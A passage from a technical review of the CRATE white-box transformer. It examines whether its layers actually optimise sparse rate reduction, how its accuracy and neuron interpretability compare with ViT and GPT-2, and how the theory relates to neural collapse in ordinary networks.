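Yu and colleagues call this part of the derivation "heuristic". In their appendix, they derive a similar block more carefully, but they assume that all tokens have length one and are perpendicular to each other. They expect this to hold at the start of training, when the subspaces are random. The assumption fits a trained network less well, because compression is supposed to gather many tokens into a few directions.

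### Measurements in trained networks

Yu and colleagues passed 1,000 ImageNet images through trained CRATE models and recorded the compression term after each attention block and the share of nonzero entries after each ISTA block. Both fell in most layers. The main exception was the last layer, where the share of nonzero entries rose, which they attribute to the linear classifier that follows. The learned subspaces were approximately perpendicular to each other, more so in later layers. The layers of an untrained network did not optimise either quantity effectively, but they improved during training.

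These measurements support the overall picture, in which tokens become more compressed and sparser through the network. They are weaker evidence about the attention block, because an ISTA block comes between one attention output and the next, and either block could cause the curve to fall. A direct test would compare the compression term before and after a single attention block, using the same subspaces for both.

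### Accuracy

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7% | 95.5% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2% | 96.0% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% | 96.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% | 97.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% | 96.6% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% | 97.2% |

Yu and colleagues call these results very close to those of ViT, which is fair for CRATE-Base but less so for CRATE-Tiny and CRATE-Large. On ImageNet, CRATE-Base is 1.6 points behind a ViT of the same size, while CRATE-Tiny is 4.8 points behind its counterpart. CRATE-Large is slightly less accurate than a ViT with less than a tenth of its parameters. Even so, CRATE was a large advance on ReduNet, whose main tests used small images of digits.

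Yu and colleagues expected that a dictionary with more elements than a token has entries would help CRATE scale. In 2024 the group built such a network, CRATE-α, which Buchanan and colleagues present as a way to widen the network. Its largest version reached 85.1% on ImageNet after pre-training on a larger collection of images. CRATE-α also uses a second, separately trained matrix to turn the sparse code back into a token, and adds a skip connection around the block. These changes make the block more like an ordinary MLP. The sparse code now exists only inside the block, and the tokens passed to the next layer need not be sparse.

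### The sign objection

In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) make the most serious criticism of the derivation. They argue that the attention step, with its skip connection, raises the rate it is meant to lower.

To check the argument numerically, suppose the tokens have a singular value σ = 1 along some direction of a subspace, with γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1. This direction contributes ½ ln(1 + σ²) = 0.347 nats to the compression term. The slope is σ/(1 + σ²) = 0.5, so true gradient descent moves σ to 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the contribution falls to 0.322 nats.

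The two-term series replaces the slope with σ − σ³. The first part, σ, comes from the first-order term of the expansion and shrinks the tokens. The second part, −σ³, is a correction that keeps them from shrinking too much. The layer Z + MSSA(Z) keeps only the correction. Descent on it moves σ from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × 1³ = 1.1, and the contribution rises to 0.396. Both increase for every positive σ, since −σ³ is then negative.

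Hu and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 196 random tokens of 384 entries, six random subspaces and 12 layers of attention without ISTA blocks. The compression term, measured with the same subspaces before and after each step, rose at every layer. Exact gradient descent lowered it. The truncated step raised the term with or without the softmax.

### The weighted form

The formula Yu and colleagues derived, before they simplified it, does include the first-order term. It reduces the skip connection's weight to 1 − κγ, which is 0.9 in the example. The new value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1³ = 1.0, so the weighted form avoids the increase but leaves the value unchanged, when it should have fallen to 0.95.

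How closely the weighted form matches true descent depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, the weighted form gives 0.4625 and true descent gives 0.46. At σ = 2, they give 2.6 and 1.96. The series behind the weighted form is valid only if γσ² is less than one. Above that limit, the correction is larger than the term it corrects.

This explains another result in the appendix of the paper by Hu and colleagues, where the compression term still rose when they kept the first-order term. If the entries of their random tokens had a variance of one, the squared singular values in each subspace averaged 196, far above the limit. Yu and colleagues assume tokens of length one, which helps at first because 196 such tokens spread over 384 dimensions have an average squared singular value of only 0.5. But if the tokens gather in a single subspace of 64 dimensions, the average is 3.1, so at γ = 1 the approximation gets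 worse as compression succeeds.

The softmax limits the damage by turning the cubic term into a weighted average, which cannot be longer than the longest token. Hu and colleagues tested the full two-term step without the softmax and the truncated step with it. They did not test the formula Yu and colleagues derived, which is the weighted form with the softmax.

But that formula can't justify the layer as built, because the skip connection has a weight of one only if κγ is zero, and then the attention term is also zero.

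### Relative compression

A layer can also compress tokens in a weaker sense, by making strong directions stronger relative to weak ones. This matters because CRATE rescales its tokens before each block, which removes much of the effect of overall length. The next table shows how four updates change two singular values, 1 and 0.5, again with γ = 1 and a step of 0.1, but without the softmax. In the sign-corrected update, which Hu and colleagues propose, the layer subtracts the attention output instead of adding it.

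| Update | 1 becomes | 0.5 becomes | Smaller value as a share of the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| True descent | 0.95 | 0.46 | 48% |
| Truncated step, as in CRATE | 1.10 | 0.51 | 47% |
| Weighted form | 1.00 | 0.46 | 46% |
| Sign-corrected step | 0.90 | 0.49 | 54% |

The truncated step changes the ratio in the same direction as true descent. If we rescale both values to their original total squared length, the compression term is lower than before the step. The sign-corrected step lowers the term before rescaling, but it shrinks the strong direction more than the weak one, so after rescaling the term is higher than before the step. Hu and colleagues are therefore right that the layer is not a descent step on Rᶜ. But their correction isn't a good approximation of one either, and in this simplified case the original layer still concentrates the tokens in fewer directions.

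### Does the correct sign improve the network?

Hu and colleagues trained several versions on CIFAR-10 that differed only in how the attention block handles its output. All of them had 12 layers and 384-dimensional tokens.

| Version | What happens to the heads' output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual (CRATE-C) | Mapped back by the subspace matrices and added | 76.87% |
| Fixed | Multiplied by a fixed random matrix and added | 80.73% |
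| Sign-corrected (CRATE-N) | Mapped back by the subspace matrices and subtracted | 81.52% |
| Identity | Added as it is | 83.18% |
| Transposed (CRATE-T) | Multiplied by the transpose of the subspace matrices and added | 85.49% |
| Practical (CRATE) | Multiplied by a freely trained matrix and added | 86.67% |

Correcting the sign improves accuracy by 4.65 points, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that following the objective more closely helps. The rest of the table makes that doubtful, because the identity and transposed versions are not descent steps on the compression term, yet both beat the sign-corrected version. Even a fixed random matrix is nearly as good. It is equally plausible that mapping the output back through the same subspaces is a poor choice and that almost any alternative improves on it.

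In the practical version, training can give the free output matrix any sign, so the attention block may add to the tokens along some directions and subtract along others. We therefore can't conclude from the sign argument that the block raises the rate, or from the derivation that it lowers it, and would have to measure the effect in each trained network. Hu and colleagues write that the free matrix "sacrifices the mathematical interpretability" of the framework. The matrix also accounts for 1.77 million of this network's 5.71 million parameters.

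### The objective before and after training

Hu and colleagues also measured the whole objective at each layer, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. This loss is λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ − R, with λ = 0.1. In untrained networks of all four main versions (C, N, T and the practical one), this loss fell almost steadily through the first nine of 12 layers and then rose. As the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the loss at each layer increased, except in the last few layers of the conceptual version.

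Yu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their measurements, the untrained network did poorly and training helped. The two groups used different images and measured different quantities. Yu and colleagues tracked compression and sparsity separately, while the combined loss also includes the expansion term R.

The combined loss may also depend heavily on sparsity. With 196 tokens of 384 entries each, ‖Z‖₀ can reach 75,264 and add 7,526 to the loss, while the compression term for random tokens with a variance of one is about 980 nats. The loss can therefore fall because ISTA blocks set entries to zero, even if attention raises the compression term. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that the ReLU in the ISTA block may itself help compression, but they leave the question open.

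They conjecture that an untrained network compresses too much and discards useful information, which training restores. If so, training towards the labels works against optimising the objective, at least in these small networks. The forward pass may still lower the loss layer by layer, but the best-trained network isn't the one that lowers it most.

A third result is more favourable to the objective. Hu and colleagues trained 64 networks that varied in batch size, learning rate, width, dropout and attention block, and stopped each when its training loss reached 0.01. They then compared each network's sparse-rate-reduction loss, averaged across layers, with its generalisation gap, the difference between validation and training loss. For networks of width 384, Kendall's rank correlation was 0.445, so in about 72% of pairs the network with the lower sparse-rate-reduction loss also had the smaller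 gap. The best of the 22 other measures they tried, based on the classifier's margin, reached 0.415. At width 768, the correlation for sparse-rate-reduction loss was 0.407.

This doesn't conflict with the rise during training, because it compares finished networks. But a correlation across 32 networks at each width can't show that a lower loss causes better generalisation. To test this more directly, Hu and colleagues added the sparse-rate-reduction loss to the training loss. Applying it to the last layer raised the practical version's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.67% to 86.79% and the conceptual version's from 76.87% to 77.61%. Applying it to a randomly chosen layer at each step lowered accuracy in all four versions by 1.2 to 1.9 points. If a lower loss were a major cause of good generalisation, the benefit would probably be larger and more consistent.

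### Later designs

In the 2026 textbook, Buchanan and colleagues still write the CRATE layer as Z + MSSA(Z) and report that compression and sparsity improve through the layers "as predicted by theory". The book also presents newer architectures with different justifications.

The attention-only transformer of 2025 drops the ISTA block and keeps only MSSA and the skip connection. Its justification is subspace denoising, which assumes that each token consists of a signal in its own subspace and a small amount of noise in the others, and that the subspaces are perpendicular. Buchanan and colleagues state a theorem for a slightly modified attention step, in which softmax weights above a threshold τ become τ and all others become zero. According to the theorem, with high probability, every layer multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 1 + ητ, where η is the step size.

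The ratio improves because the signal grows and the noise doesn't change. If ητ = 0.1, a signal of 1 and noise of 0.5 become 1.1 and 0.5, so the ratio goes from 2 to 2.2. This is the same increase from 1 to 1.1 that Hu and colleagues object to, and the compression term does go up. The theorem therefore resolves the objection only by changing the criterion, so that the purpose of the plus sign is to raise the signal-to-noise ratio instead of lowering the coding rate. It also assumes that the subspaces are known and that the tokens follow the model, and training guarantees neither. On ImageNet, this network reached 71.7% with 22 million parameters, compared with 72.4% for a ViT of the same size.

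The token statistics transformer, also from 2025, replaces the approximation that caused the problem. Its derivation starts from an upper bound on the compression term. The exact term depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix, which take a lot of computation. The bound instead rotates the matrix using a learned matrix and uses the diagonal entries of the result. It is exact if the rotation lines up with the main directions of the tokens. The gradient of the bound has a simple formula without a matrix inverse, so it doesn't require truncating a series.

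Each step shrinks a token's coordinates by an amount that depends on the average squared coordinate of all tokens in the same group. In the earlier example, it moves σ from 1 to 0.95, exactly as true descent does. The layer never compares tokens in pairs, so the computation it needs grows linearly with the number of tokens rather than quadratically. The gradient is exact only if each token's degree of membership in each group is held fixed, but the network recomputes the memberships from the tokens at every layer.

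In January 2026, Liu, Hou and colleagues modified this design in *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR² Objective*. In the token statistics transformer, a token's membership depends on the length of its projection onto each subspace. Liu and colleagues instead compute memberships with separate trained weights and use them to switch off some subspaces for each image. They keep the minus sign of a descent step. With almost the same number of parameters, ImageNet accuracy rose from 65.42% to 66.87% for the small model and from 77.90% to 78.98% for the larger one, which has 22 million parameters.

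They also prove that their version achieves a larger rate reduction, and measure the compression term at each layer on 1,000 validation images to confirm that attention still compresses. The proof works because switching off subspaces removes positive contributions from the compression term. By the same argument, switching off all of them would be best, so a lower compression term doesn't show that the remaining subspaces describe the tokens better.

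In their published code, the output of the attention step also passes through a freely trained linear layer before it rejoins the skip connection. Training can reverse the minus sign through this layer, as it can through CRATE's free output matrix, so the derivation guarantees a descent step only for the version without that layer.

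## Whether people can read the features of CRATE

CRATE's layers are designed to compress tokens and make them sparse. Even if every layer did this, people still wouldn't know what any part of the network responds to in a picture or a sentence. CRATE's designers have looked for parts that people can interpret in two studies, one of attention heads in image classifiers and one of single neurons in language models. CRATE mostly scored higher than a standard transformer in both, but neither study tested whether the coding rate was responsible.

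### Object outlines in attention maps

A heat map can show how much weight an attention head gives to each patch of an image. In 2021, researchers reported that heat maps from vision transformers trained with DINO, a method that doesn't use labels, often followed the outlines of objects, while heat maps from the same architecture trained to classify images did not. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* that CRATE produces such outlines even when trained only to classify labeled images.

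They trained CRATE and ViT on the same 14 million labelled images, with no outlines in the training data. They then turned each network's heat maps into masks and scored them:

1. Within one head, take the attention weights between the class token (the one that the classifier reads) and all the patch tokens.
2. Arrange the weights in the same grid as the patches.
3. Set the highest 60% of the weights to one and the rest to zero, which gives a mask.
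4. Divide the area that the mask shares with a human-drawn outline by the area that either of them covers.
5. For each kind of object, keep the score of the head that matches best, and average the results.

They also used MaskCut, an existing method that groups patches with similar tokens and treats each group as an object. They scored the results by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Network | Training | Overlap with outlines (PASCAL VOC) | MaskCut detection (COCO) | MaskCut outlines (COCO) |
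|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Small | Labels | 23.9% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| CRATE-Base | Labels | 23.6% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| ViT-Small | Labels | 14.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-Base | Labels | 19.2% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ViT-Small | DINO | 27.0% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| ViT-Base | DINO | 27.3% | 2.5 | 1.8 |

CRATE scored higher than the ViT trained on labels in every column but lower than the ViT trained with DINO. All the scores are low, partly because the third step, as the appendix describes it, makes every mask cover 60% of the image. If an object fills a fifth of the image, even a mask that contains all of it scores only 33%, while a random mask of the same size scores about 18%. The table doesn't include random masks, so it is unclear how far the weaker ViT scores are from chance.

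The fifth step uses the human outlines to choose the head. The overlap therefore measures whether some head follows the object, and a person without the outlines would still have to find that head. This applies equally to CRATE and ViT, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

After fine-tuning on the standard ImageNet task, CRATE-Base also classified images less accurately than a ViT-Base, at 79.5% compared with 85.8%. It had fewer parameters, 39 million compared with 103 million.

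### Which block produces the outlines

Yu and colleagues trained two hybrids of the small networks, each with one block from CRATE and one from ViT.

| Attention block | Second block | Overlap with outlines | MaskCut detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSSA | ISTA | 23.9% | 0.8 |
| MSSA | MLP | 22.0% | 0.2 |
| Standard | ISTA | 18.4% | 0.0 |
| Standard | MLP | 14.1% | 0.0 |

The attention block matters more on the overlap measure. Putting MSSA into a ViT adds 7.9 points, while putting in the ISTA block adds 4.3. Every variant with MSSA showed clear outlines in the displayed heat maps. MaskCut detection scores rose much above zero only with both blocks, although the scores are so small that the differences between them are hard to interpret.

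The hybrids show which block matters but not why it works. An MSSA head has only one matrix, so it gives the most weight to patches whose projections resemble that of the class token. This could favour object outlines whether or not the block lowers the coding rate. Yu and colleagues mention that Geoffrey Hinton had independently suggested making the query, key and value matrices equal, in work on how networks might represent wholes and their parts. The derivation doesn't guarantee that a trained MSSA block compresses its tokens, so testing whether compression explains the result would require measuring the compression term in all four networks and comparing it with the overlap scores.

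Yu and colleagues report that CRATE's MaskCut scores improve in deeper layers, which they consider consistent with a network that optimises its objective step by step. The improvement is equally consistent with any network that gradually builds up information about objects, and ViT-Base's scores also rose slightly with depth.

### Heads for legs and ears

To find out what individual heads respond to, Yu and colleagues passed images such as a photograph of a horse through CRATE and inspected the heads in the second-to-last layer. They picked four heads that seemed to have a meaning and displayed their maps for other images. One head highlighted the legs of different animals, and the others highlighted bodies, faces and ears.

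This is a better test than the rows of images in the first MCR² paper because it applies the heads to new images. In the earlier paper, the same images were used both to guess a feature's meaning and to support that guess. But Yu and colleagues selected the heads by eye and don't report how often the "legs" head finds legs. They also don't report a similar search through a ViT, so it isn't clear whether such heads are special to CRATE. One could score every head in both networks using images in which people have outlined the parts of animals.

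Another of their experiments suggests that such labels can be fragile. They added noise to a growing share of an image's pixels and examined the heads of the smaller CRATE model. One head that had responded to the texture of a door shifted to edges as the noise increased. The label "door texture", if based on clean images, would have been wrong for the noisy ones.

### How one model scores another's neurons

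A neuron, in this literature, is one entry in the hidden layer of a transformer's MLP, and its activation is the value it takes for a given token. A language model has thousands of neurons, too many for people to inspect. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore had one language model explain the neurons of another. Bai and Ma (2025), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, used the method to compare CRATE with GPT-2, a standard transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. For each neuron, it works as follows:

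1. Run the network on a large body of text and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show an explainer model the excerpts in which the neuron was most active, with the activations. It writes a short description, such as "words about gene expression".
3. Give a simulator model the description and some excerpts without their activations. It predicts the activation at each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

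The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activations, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Suppose the neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 6, and the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. It correctly predicts activity on one of the two tokens where the neuron is active but misses the other, and the score is 0.75.

Bai and Ma used three versions of the third step. The top-and-random version tests the description on five excerpts where the neuron is most active and five random ones, each 64 tokens long. The random-only version uses five random excerpts. The Anthropic version, named after the company that designed it, uses excerpts of at most eight tokens from across the neuron's range of activation.

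### CRATE and GPT-2 compared

Bai and Ma adapted CRATE to predict the next token in a text. They kept later tokens from affecting earlier ones and widened the ISTA block so that its sparse code had as many entries as GPT-2's hidden layer. The code had 512 entries per layer in the three smallest models and 3,072 in the other two. They then trained CRATE and GPT-2 on the same texts. The table gives the average scores, multiplied by 100.

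| Layers | Top-and-random: CRATE | GPT-2 | Random-only: CRATE | GPT-2 | Anthropic: CRATE | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 | 4.2 | 6.95 | 1.95 | 11.35 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.57 | 8.43 | 1.37 | 11.23 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 | 5.4 | 6.36 | 3.14 | 10.4 | 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.34 | 5.12 | 2.67 | 8.88 | 8.65 |

The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of "up to 103%", which comes from the random-only scores of the six-layer models, 6.36 for CRATE and 3.14 for GPT-2. The three-layer CRATE scored six times as high as GPT-2 on the same version, the largest ratio in the table, but such ratios are unstable when the lower score is close to zero. On the other two versions, the 12-layer CRATE scored 7% and 3% higher than GPT-2, or less than half a point. With one layer, GPT-2 scored higher on all three versions.

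All these scores are low. A description with a correlation of 0.064 accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. This method therefore leaves most neurons in both architectures unexplained, though it does slightly better on CRATE's.

The simulator also affects the result. Bai and Ma mostly used a version of LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, but they repeated the top-and-random test with the 70-billion version. For the two-layer models, CRATE's lead over GPT-2 shrank from 3.4 points to 0.15, and for the three-layer models it shrank from 4.6 to 1.6. For the six-layer models it held up, as the scores for each layer show:

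| Layer | CRATE, small simulator | GPT-2, small simulator | CRATE, large simulator | GPT-2, large simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

GPT-2 scored higher in the first and last layers, and CRATE scored higher in the four between them. Bai and Ma left the last layer out of their averages because earlier work had found that it is shaped mainly by the training task. They also stress that CRATE's scores vary less from layer to layer, which is clear in the six-layer models.

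CRATE achieved its scores but predicted text less well than GPT-2. With one layer, the validation loss was 4.06 for CRATE and 3.83 for GPT-2; with two layers, it was 3.55 and 3.23; and with three, 3.46 and 3.11. The three-layer gap of 0.35 means that GPT-2 typically gave the correct next token about 1.4 times the probability that CRATE did. The three-layer CRATE also predicted text less well than the two-layer GPT-2, which has almost the same number of parameters.

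### Sparse autoencoders, the post-hoc alternative

Many neurons in ordinary language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as numbers and capitalised words. One proposed reason is superposition: a layer may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate properties from a finished model. It is a small extra network that maps a layer's activations a to a much longer list h, and then reconstructs the activations from h:

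h = ReLU(W₁(a − b₂) + b₁) and â = W₂h + b₂.

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in h. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of h to zero. Bai and Ma made h 16 times as long as a, so h has 8,192 entries for a layer with 512 neurons. Researchers can explain and score each entry as if it were a neuron.

Bai and Ma object that the autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, so changing an entry of h to steer the language model also introduces an error into the model. CRATE computes its sparse code as part of its normal operation, so one can change an entry without this error. They also point out that training the autoencoders takes up to a day per layer on a high-end graphics processor for their larger models.

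In a direct comparison of models with one to three layers, whether CRATE or GPT-2 with autoencoders did better depended on the scoring method. On the top-and-random version, the three-layer CRATE averaged 9.1, GPT-2 with autoencoders 6.4 and GPT-2 alone 3.6. On the Anthropic version, GPT-2 with autoencoders averaged about 16.7 over all six layers of the three models, and CRATE averaged 11.1.

Bai and Ma then trained autoencoders on CRATE too, and its Anthropic score rose by less than GPT-2's had. They take this as a sign that CRATE's own representations are closer to optimal. But CRATE started from a higher score, and with autoencoders it averaged 16.9, almost the same as GPT-2. So most of CRATE's small advantage on this measure disappears when both models have autoencoders.

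### Sparser neurons can score lower

Bai and Ma explain the poor results of GPT-2's autoencoders on long excerpts by pointing out that nearly 99% of the autoencoders' entries were zero. A neuron that is active on one token in a thousand, independently on each token, would be inactive throughout 73% of samples of five 64-token excerpts. In those samples its activations can't correlate with anything, however good its description is.

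This also affects the comparison between CRATE and GPT-2, because the appendix reports that CRATE's activations are denser than GPT-2's. The 103% comes from the random-only version, where CRATE's neurons are therefore more likely to be active in the sample. Some of the gain may reflect how often neurons are active rather than how well people could describe them.

It also complicates the paper's explanation that built-in sparse coding produces the gain, since the higher-scoring neurons were less sparse. Bai and Ma reply that the two kinds of activation aren't equivalent. GPT-2 adds the output of its hidden layer to the existing token through a skip connection, and the result isn't sparse at all. In CRATE, the sparse code determines the block's entire output. This difference between the architectures doesn't remove the effect of density on the scores.

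### How far to trust the scores

A high score shows that a description predicts when a neuron is active on a certain sample of text, but it doesn't show what the network does with the activation. OpenAI acknowledged this limit when it announced the method, giving the example of a neuron that responds to full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring descriptions could fail on unusual text, because they only describe a correlation. Finding out what a neuron does requires changing its activation and watching the output. Bai and Ma did this for a few CRATE neurons and found that the tokens that became more probable matched the descriptions, but they show selected examples and no success rate.

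The choice of excerpts can also mislead. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions. In one test, they added random wrong inputs to those a correct description covers, doubling the total, and checked whether the score fell. Correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons with an ordinary sample, but for only 60.3% with top-and-random sampling. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs. The description "animals" fits all its most active inputs, so a sample with many of these will rarely reveal that the description is too broad. Bai and Ma acknowledge that the top-and-random version of their score tends to accept such descriptions. Their random-only version avoids the problem but uses very little text per neuron.

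Another difficulty is that untrained networks can score well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained language models and on copies with random weights. They used a scoring method that needs less computation, in which a language model judges from a feature's description whether the right tokens are marked. In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. The random copies' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe, while features in the deeper layers of the trained models responded to a wider range.

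The gap between trained and random models was larger in small models like those Bai and Ma studied, so this finding may apply less to CRATE. Bai and Ma could have checked this by scoring untrained versions of CRATE and GPT-2, but they don't report doing so. Researchers still rely on the correlation. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system of language-model agents that explains polysemantic neurons, uses it to measure how "faithful" a description is. But the correlation doesn't test faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because it doesn't involve the model's output.

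### Sparse coding or rate reduction

Even if CRATE's neurons are somewhat easier to describe, rate reduction may not be the reason, because CRATE differs from GPT-2 in several other ways.

Bai and Ma gave both architectures the same number of hidden neurons, so the width of the hidden layer can't explain the difference by itself. But they didn't try other widths, so they can't say whether the narrow ISTA block of the original CRATE would have done as well.

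They considered whether weaker performance could be the explanation by comparing two stages in the training of the 12-layer CRATE. As the loss fell from 2.38 to 2.29, the top-and-random score rose slightly, from 6.6 to 6.8, so a worse CRATE isn't necessarily more readable. But the two stages are close together, and both are from CRATE. A better control would be a GPT-2 stopped early in training, when its loss equals CRATE's.

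To control for the number of parameters, they compared the 12-layer CRATE with the six-layer GPT-2, since each has about 81 million. CRATE scored higher on all three versions, though the two models differ in depth.

No experiment in the paper separates the effects of the two CRATE blocks. The gain could come from the ISTA block, from the single attention matrix, or from the missing skip connection around the ISTA block. Bai and Ma credit sparse coding, but the attention block mattered more in the image study. They measured the sparsity of the activations but did not report coding rates, so their results can't show whether models or layers with more compression have more readable neurons.

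Other work shows that architecture can affect readability even when the design doesn't use coding rate. OpenAI found that changing a model's activation function raised its scores. Anthropic tried a softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function meant to discourage superposition. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, SoLU made more neurons interpretable but hurt performance. Adding a normalisation step restored performance, possibly by letting some superposition back in through small activations.

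The need to replace ordinary neurons is also less certain than it was in 2024. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the computation of standard language models can be described as sparsely with their MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. In a causal test on subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Most of the evidence for CRATE's neurons does not come from causal tests.

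There appears to be no independent replication of the CRATE language-model results. A master's thesis by Bai (2025) has the same title and abstract as the paper, so it doesn't count as one. A useful replication would train language models with all four combinations of attention and second block, as in the image study. Stopping training at the same loss would rule out performance as an explanation for differences in neuron scores, and measuring the compression term alongside those scores would show whether the two are related.

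## Whether the account extends to ordinary networks

Few people train networks on MCR² or derive them from a coding-rate objective. But in their long paper on CRATE, Yu and colleagues write that popular architectures, including transformers, "can be viewed as realizing iterative schemes" to optimise sparse rate reduction. If they are right, coding-rate geometry would also help people understand networks already in wide use. Researchers know a good deal about the geometry of a classifier's last layer, but much less about the inner layers of transformers.

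### Neural collapse

The best evidence that ordinary training produces simple geometry is neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. Training shrinks the features of each class to their mean, spreads the class means at equal angles, and aligns each mean with the classifier's weights for that class. With K classes, the cosine similarity between any two class means, measured from the average of all features, is −1/(K − 1), so with ten classes the means are 96.4 degrees apart.

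Theorists first explained collapse by treating features as free variables, as the theorems about MCR² do, and critics called this too simple. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, answer part of the criticism. They prove that the best possible weights for a network with a penalty on large weights and either cross-entropy or squared-error loss give approximately collapsed features. The approximation gets tighter as networks get deeper. The proof covers only the global optimum on the training data, so it doesn't show that training reaches it, although deeper networks did collapse more in their experiments. It also assumes that identical inputs always have the same label, which is reasonable for photographs but usually false for text, where the same words can have several continuations.

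Neural collapse resembles the optimum of MCR² in that each class becomes low-dimensional and separate from the others, but its ΔR is low. In the earlier example of ten classes in 128 dimensions, collapsed features of length one have a ΔR of 12.4 nats, compared with 13.6 for perpendicular lines and 49.9 for perpendicular 12-dimensional subspaces. With two classes, collapse puts the means at opposite ends of a single line, where ΔR is zero.

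The angles also depend on the loss. Súkeník and colleagues prove that the optimal class means are perpendicular instead when the loss is squared error and no constant is added to the class scores. Neural collapse is therefore good evidence that training simplifies last-layer features, but it doesn't show that training maximises rate reduction.

### One point or one subspace per class

As Buchanan and colleagues object, a reader can learn only the network's chosen class from a perfectly collapsed feature vector. But the reader can still fully explain the last step, because the vector is one of K known points, each aligned with the weights for its class.

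MCR² doesn't ensure that a subspace's coordinates correspond to anything in the photographs. Until someone establishes what the coordinates mean, a reader can learn little from the subspace beyond the label.

### Measurements inside standard vision transformers

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues repeated their layer-by-layer measurements of compression and sparsity on pretrained vision transformers (ViTs). They also counted entries below thresholds of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, which would reveal entries that are small but not exactly zero. They concluded that a standard ViT does not optimise sparse rate reduction.

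They present this as a point in favour of CRATE's design, but it undermines the broader claim that the objective explains transformers. The standard network is also more accurate. On ImageNet, the small CRATE reached 74.2% and the corresponding ViT 80.9%. The hybrid with ViT's attention block reached 77.8%, and the one with ViT's MLP reached 79.2%. Because standard blocks have more weights, these results don't establish that optimising the objective reduces accuracy, but they do show that a transformer can work well without optimising it.

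The compression term requires a subspace for each attention head, which is a problem for measuring it in ordinary networks, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge in their work on CRATE. In CRATE, each head's single matrix defines the subspace, but a standard head's query, key and value matrices may describe three different ones, and the theory does not specify which to use. For example, suppose all the tokens lie along a horizontal line with a singular value of 1, and γ = 1. If the query matrix picks out the horizontal direction and the value matrix the vertical one, the compression term is 0.347 nats using the query matrix's subspace and zero using the value matrix's.

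Yu and colleagues don't specify which matrix they used when they describe the ViT experiment. This omission makes their negative result weaker than it looks, though it would have weakened a positive result too. Class-based ΔR avoids the problem because it needs only feature vectors and labels, so researchers could track it through the layers of any classifier.

### Running out of dimensions

The dimensions of mutually orthogonal subspaces cannot add up to more than the width of the feature space. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the feature vectors of a ViT-Base have 768 entries, so the classes cannot all have mutually orthogonal subspaces, even one-dimensional ones. For the penalised objective, the 2024 theorem of Wang and colleagues implies that the features of at least 232 classes collapse to zero at every local maximum. Fixing the feature lengths prevents this, but then some classes cannot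 be orthogonal to each other, and the theorems no longer describe the optimum.

Perfect neural collapse doesn't fit either, because 1,000 equally spaced class means need 999 dimensions. For single lines, however, the shortage of dimensions is mild. Among 1,000 lines in 768 dimensions, some pair must meet at 89 degrees or less, but 89 degrees is still very close to a right angle.

The shortage becomes serious when each class needs many dimensions. At 40 dimensions per class, roughly the estimated intrinsic dimension of ImageNet as a whole, 1,000 classes would need 40,000 dimensions, or 52 times the width of the network. The closest directions in two randomly placed 40-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space are only about 64 degrees apart. Preserving more variety within each class therefore makes it harder to keep the classes apart.

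### Superposition

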